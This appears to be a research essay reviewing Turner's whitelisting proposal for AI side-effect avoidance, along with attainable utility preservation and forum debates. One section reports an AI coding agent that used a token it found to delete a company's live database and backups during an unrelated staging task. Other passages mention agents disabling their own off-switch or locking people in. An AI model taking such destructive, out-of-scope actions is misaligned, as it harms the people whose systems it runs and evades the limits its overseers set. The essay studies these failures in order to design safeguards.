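A list of allowed actions can prevent damage because a program can check an action before carrying it out. But the same action can have very different effects depending on its target. For example, the same command can delete a temporary file or a thesis. A list of allowed effects applies however an effect is produced, including in ways the list's writer never thought of, but the check usually comes after the damage.

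None of the systems in the table has the learned list of effects that Turner proposed. Such a list would be fairly easy to build in software. A program would take snapshots before and after each ordinary run and add every kind of row change it found to the list. The Good–Turing estimate described earlier would then indicate how much the list was still missing.

A designer can let the agent work on a copy of the data, then compare the copy with the original and apply the changes only if the list allows them. This works for files and database rows, but not for emails or payments, which have to leave the copy to have any effect.

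### The deletion of a production database

Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that on 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing.

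A company called Railway hosted the database. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send Railway a "volumeDelete" command for the disk volume that held the live data. Nobody had asked it to delete a database, but it had treated the deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that his company had created the token for routine work on web domains and did not know it could delete volumes. Railway did not ask for confirmation before deleting the volume.

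The backups also seemed to be gone, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported a 30-hour outage. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported that Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full.

Snapshots would naturally have been taken of the staging environment, where the agent's task was, and would have missed the deletion because the volume was outside it. Snapshots of the whole Railway account would have shown that the volume had disappeared. The check would have flagged this immediately, but the data would already have been gone.

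A list of allowed actions could have stopped the command, depending on how detailed the list was. The agent sent the command with curl, a common program for making web requests. A list that only named permitted programs would probably have included curl and let the command through. A list of permitted Railway commands without volumeDelete would have blocked it. If the system had learned that list from ordinary runs, it might have included volumeDelete, because developers may well delete test volumes in staging. The list would then permit volumeDelete everywhere unless the entry was limited to staging.

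Railway's main change was to make deletions reversible. Its website already delayed the deletion of a volume by 48 hours, and Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same delay for commands that programs send. This makes a check on effects much more useful, because a daily comparison of the whole account would now find the deletion while the owner could still restore the volume. *Planarian* (2026), which deals with undoing agents' mistakes, argues that recovery has to cover remote systems as well as the agent's own machine.

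Railway can also hold back a set of changes and show the user the differences before they take effect. A program could compare those differences with a whitelist and ask a person only about the ones that aren't on it. This could have saved the PocketOS database only if Railway had also held back commands sent with a token, but in April it carried those out immediately.

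## Why the proposal was not developed further

No one seems to have published a replication of Turner's grid-world experiment or tested a learned whitelist of transitions in anything larger. The posts that the forum lists as linking to Turner's are mainly newsletters, prize news, surveys of impact measures and his own later writing, and the latest is from July 2020. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, which Turner wrote with Neale Ratzlaff and Prasad Tadepalli that year, leaves whitelisting out of its review of earlier work.

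The closest thing to a further test was Turner's September 2018 estimate of how a whitelisting agent would do in seven small grid worlds designed to expose side effects and related faults. He expected it to pass only the one with a vase if the whitelist had no entries chosen for those worlds, and five if the list was properly filled. In the other two, he expected it to push a box irreversibly into a corner and to disable its own off-switch. The whitelist would presumably allow the first because moving a box doesn't change what kind of object it is.

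A later paper, *Safety through Permissibility* (2024), comes close to the idea. It distinguishes between deciding whether an action is permissible before the agent takes it and deciding after seeing the state it leads to. The paper takes the first approach, because an agent that finds out only afterwards may already be in an unsafe state. Turner's penalty has this weakness whenever the agent can't predict what its action will do.

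### A new measure within three months

The simplest explanation is that Turner found an approach he preferred. His follow-up work on clinginess had led him to a trade-off between agents that restrain people and agents that use them, which he took as strong evidence that "impact" had no simple core. He then decided that the problem was thinking about effects on the world at all. On 18 September 2018 he proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises an agent for changing its own ability to achieve various goals.

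In the form that Turner and his colleagues later used, the reward is

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here Qᵢ(s, a) measures how well the agent could achieve the i-th of n auxiliary goals after taking action a, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ is the penalty weight. In one of Turner's examples, an agent earns 1 point for tipping red paint onto a square and can also enter a closet through a one-way door. Its four auxiliary goals are a painted square, an unpainted square, being in the closet and being outside it. Tipping the paint puts one goal out of reach, so the average change is ¼, and entering the closet puts two out of reach, so the average change is ½. With λ = 2, painting scores ½ and entering the closet scores −1. The agent therefore paints the square and stays out of the closet, though nobody has told it which changes are acceptable.

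The new method won Turner one of two $7,500 first prizes in the next round of the AI Alignment Prize, as Mowshowitz and Slepnev reported in *Announcement*. By 2020 he and his colleagues had moved from testing it in worlds with dozens of states to testing it in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die. They used a single auxiliary goal, which a program had derived from 100,000 steps of random exploration. Across four tasks, the AUP agent caused between 28% and about 75% of the side effects that an ordinary agent did. On the most chaotic task it also earned 11% more reward.

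Whitelisting offered nothing comparable. But Turner's change of direction explains only why he stopped working on it. He had published his code, so others could have continued it.

He later became less hopeful about impact measures in general. In an interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021), he distinguished the modest aim of getting a robot not to break things from the ambitious aim of making very advanced AI safe by limiting its impact. He had lost enthusiasm for the second. Even if someone built a reliable "impact knob", he expected competing firms to keep raising the allowed impact until one of them went too far. He also didn't think that limiting impact addressed inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained system pursues the goal its designers trained it on. And he thought the greatest loss from a very advanced AI would come from it taking power rather than from it breaking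 things. All three points apply to a whitelist. The last is a particular problem because an agent can acquire money, passwords or influence without changing the class of any object.

### Lost keys and locked rooms

In October 2019 Turner argued that an event is a big deal to someone when it changes how well they can get what they want, and that impact is not primarily about the state of the world. He gave his own earlier view, that impact is closely related to changes in what objects are, as an example of the mistake. He asked readers to find events that barely change what objects are but feel important, or the reverse. His own examples of the first kind included losing your keys, being locked in a room, failing a critical test, losing much of your memory and taking a pill that makes murder seem acceptable. For the reverse, he imagined someone jumbling stars that nobody can ever reach, a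 vast physical change that would not matter to us.

He also argued that our sense of impact does not come from a description of the world's contents. If it did, it should depend on which description we use, but a $20,000 bonus presumably feels just as welcome to someone who has no idea what matter is made of.

Turner had several counterexamples. One good counterexample is enough to refute a theory, but a safeguard that has them can still be useful if it prevents some damage and doesn't make the remaining cases worse. How much the counterexamples matter therefore depends on which of these events a robot might cause and what a whitelist would do about each.

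| Event | Likely result with ordinary object classes | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Robot puts the keys where their owner can't find them | No penalty | Record where objects are and who can reach them |
| Robot locks its owner in a room | No penalty | Separate classes for locked and unlocked doors |
| Robot gives its owner a pill that changes their values | At most a penalty for the missing pill | None that a camera could supply |
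| Distant stars change places | No penalty, or a pointless one if the classes include position | Ignore them or whitelist the change |

The keys and the stars are minor objections to whitelisting as a safeguard, since a household robot that sometimes mislays keys but never breaks crockery is still an improvement. The locked room is more serious, because clinginess gives an agent with an unmodified whitelist an incentive to lock people in. The pill shows a limit that better classes won't remove, because the change is inside someone's head. Given these counterexamples, whitelisting is still usable as one of several precautions for a robot with narrow work, but not as the main protection against an agent that can look for harms outside the whitelist's classes.

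AUP also has some trouble with the keys, because it measures the robot's abilities, and a robot that has hidden the keys can still fetch them. Filan raised this kind of objection on AXRP when he said that a broken vase seems bad because he can no longer use it, whatever the robot can still do. Turner replied that a person's possible actions are hard to specify. He thought the person's abilities and the robot's would stay related as long as people could correct the robot and direct it to what they wanted.

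The SafeLife experiments also leave a role for measuring side effects by the state of the world. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* scores side effects by comparing the final arrangement of green cells with the arrangement that would have arisen without the agent. This score compares objects, and the people who designed it already knew which objects mattered. An agent with a crude penalty for any difference from the starting state had fewer side effects than AUP in two of the three tasks without random events, though it earned less reward. In the task with random events, that agent wandered and usually earned no reward.

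### Demski's objection to the aim

In his comments on the original post, Demski first objected to its purpose. Turner had written that he was fairly confident whitelisting would help with safety in the short and middle term. Demski took this to mean that it might help with housecleaning robots but would stop helping before AI reached superintelligence. He thought it best to discourage people from counting such work as AI safety research. He feared that the field would drift towards work on self-driving cars, and that a large literature on protecting vases would give people a false sense of security about much more capable systems.

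Another commenter sympathised but warned that companies would fund short-term safety work whatever anyone thought of it, and that shutting out the researchers who did it might antagonise them or tempt them to exaggerate how well their methods would scale. Demski conceded that it might be better to win people over with exciting work, and admitted that this didn't fit well with what he had just said.

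Turner replied that Demski's argument would count against almost any research that didn't solve a major problem all at once, including work at OpenAI and DeepMind. He doubted that anyone who took extreme risks seriously would install a whitelist and consider the problem solved. He also thought the post might attract people who worked on near-term safety. They would agree that the engineering was sound, read about the ways it failed, and see that the problem was harder than they had thought.

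Demski then clarified that he was less worried about losing researchers than that funders and other outsiders might not be able to tell which work addressed extreme risks or how much progress it had made. He would not have objected if Turner had presented whitelisting as something interesting that doesn't work. This puzzled Turner, because the sentence Demski disliked went on to say that Turner was sceptical about scaling.

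Demski later regretted his tone and apologised for "being a jerk about it". He wrote that antagonising newcomers for considering whether their work might be useful for less advanced systems would not create a good research atmosphere. Turner accepted the apology, said he hadn't seen Demski that way, and thanked him for the criticism.

This exchange probably didn't end the work, because its immediate effect was to produce more. Demski had called clinginess the most damning fault, and Turner published his sequel on it two weeks later. But the exchange shows that whitelisting's first readers judged it by how it would behave in a superintelligent system, where Turner himself expected it to fall short. The people with most use for a modest safeguard were probably roboticists, who had their own methods for learning constraints and may never have come across a LessWrong post.

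### What an implementation would have needed

A practical explanation is that the method needed reliable object recognition and a fixed set of classes, and in 2018 nobody could supply both for an ordinary room. Recognition has improved greatly since then, though systems tested in 2026 still missed many of the changes people made to objects in videos. AUP partly avoids this difficulty because it doesn't need a name for every object, but it still has to predict how actions affect the auxiliary goals.

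The difficulty of recognising objects through a camera explains the lack of a working household robot better than it explains the lack of experiments. In a simulated world, a program can look up exactly what every object is. SafeLife has many kinds of cell, so a researcher could have listed the permitted changes and penalised the rest without using a camera. Databases offer the same advantage, but no one seems to have learned a whitelist of effects there either.

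Testing a whitelist in SafeLife might have looked too easy. The score counts disturbed green cells, so a whitelist that left out "green cell to empty cell" would contain most of the answer. Turner and his colleagues stressed that they had given their agent no knowledge of the task, which made its success more surprising and more interesting to publish. A designer who only wants an agent to avoid breaking dishes has no reason to withhold that knowledge.

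### Tasks that can't be done quietly

Wei Dai doubted in a comment that impact measures would matter in the long run, because tasks such as "make money" and "win this war" require a detailed model of the user's values anyway. An agent that makes money has to distinguish acceptable exploitation of stock-market quirks from hacking a bank. An agent fighting a war must protect civilians, but not so absolutely that an enemy using human shields becomes unbeatable.

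Turner replied that designers unsure of their agent might want an impact measure as a second line of defence. Dai accepted this, but pointed out that the existing literature treated low impact as a primary defence.

Another researcher suggested letting the agent cause whatever follows from achieving its goal, while checking those consequences against some scoring rule and minimizing other effects. Dai doubted that anyone could write such a rule without including a full account of what people value, since it would have to allow inventing and selling useful gadgets but rule out Ponzi schemes, weapon designs sold to terrorists, and gadgets that catch fire. The researcher replied that the rule could be more cautious, for example by having the agent avoid both causing and preventing certain outcomes.

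A whitelist soon runs into Dai's problem. Suppose an agent runs a shop, and its whitelist allows money to move from a customer's account to the shop's. An honest sale, a fraudulent sale and a theft all produce that transition. Allowing it therefore permits theft, but removing it from the list would stop the agent from trading. Adding conditions about consent and honesty would require the model of values that the list was meant to avoid.

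The objection is much weaker for narrow jobs. Moving a box needn't change anything except its position, and much useful work is like that. Turner's case for a second precaution is also stronger if the two protections fail for different reasons. He argued in September 2018 that an impact measure shouldn't depend on learned values, because it would then be likely to fail at the same time as the system it was backing up. A whitelist learned from recordings of ordinary work at least has different faults from a model of what people want.

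### Rewards that are not goals

Turner later attached a note to his post saying that it rests on a misconception. The post treats a reward function as specifying an agent's goal. He had come to believe that reward, in many training methods, works more like a setting for how strongly to learn from each piece of experience. He had argued this at length in 2022, mainly about policy-gradient methods, which adjust a neural network directly towards actions that turned out well. In its simplest form the adjustment is

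Δθ = α · G · ∇ log π(a | s)

where θ stands for the network's weights, π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s, and G is the total reward that followed. The gradient ∇ log π points in the direction that makes the action more likely. The constant α and the reward G together set the size of the step, and a negative G reverses it.

In the earlier vase example, the straight route scores 4 without a penalty, so training makes the robot more likely to take it. A 5-point penalty lowers the score to −1, so training makes the robot less likely to take it. The robot develops a habit of going round vases without needing to want a high score or know that a whitelist exists.

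Turner's claim that people could adjust the whitelist after deployment is weaker for an agent with a training cut-off. As *Two notions of a goal*, a LessWrong post, points out, such an agent no longer learns from reward once it is in use and only chooses actions. Editing its whitelist would change nothing until somebody trained it again.

The other claim concerns unfamiliar damage. The penalty covers every unlisted transition, but the robot learns only from the transitions it encounters in training. If the training rooms contained vases and plates but no aquariums, the robot has never been penalised for smashing an aquarium. Whether it avoids smashing one depends on how far its caution about vases generalises, so it may still cause damage that the reward penalises.

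The same reasoning makes some of the predicted failures less certain. The prediction that a clingy agent will lock the cupboards depends on the agent searching for whatever raises its score. A robot trained by this method would learn to lock cupboards only if it happened to try that, or something similar, during training. Turner also qualified his view in 2025, writing that he hadn't appreciated that language models might begin reinforcement learning already able to think about reward, in which case training could strengthen those thoughts. He regards this as an empirical question.

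His own grid-world results are largely unaffected, because Q-learning in a tiny world can try every action many times and settle on the policy that scores best. An agent that calculates R − β · P for each plan before choosing one is also a different case. It uses the whitelist in every decision, so a new entry takes effect at once, and it can count a smashed aquarium against a plan without ever having smashed one, provided it can predict the breakage.
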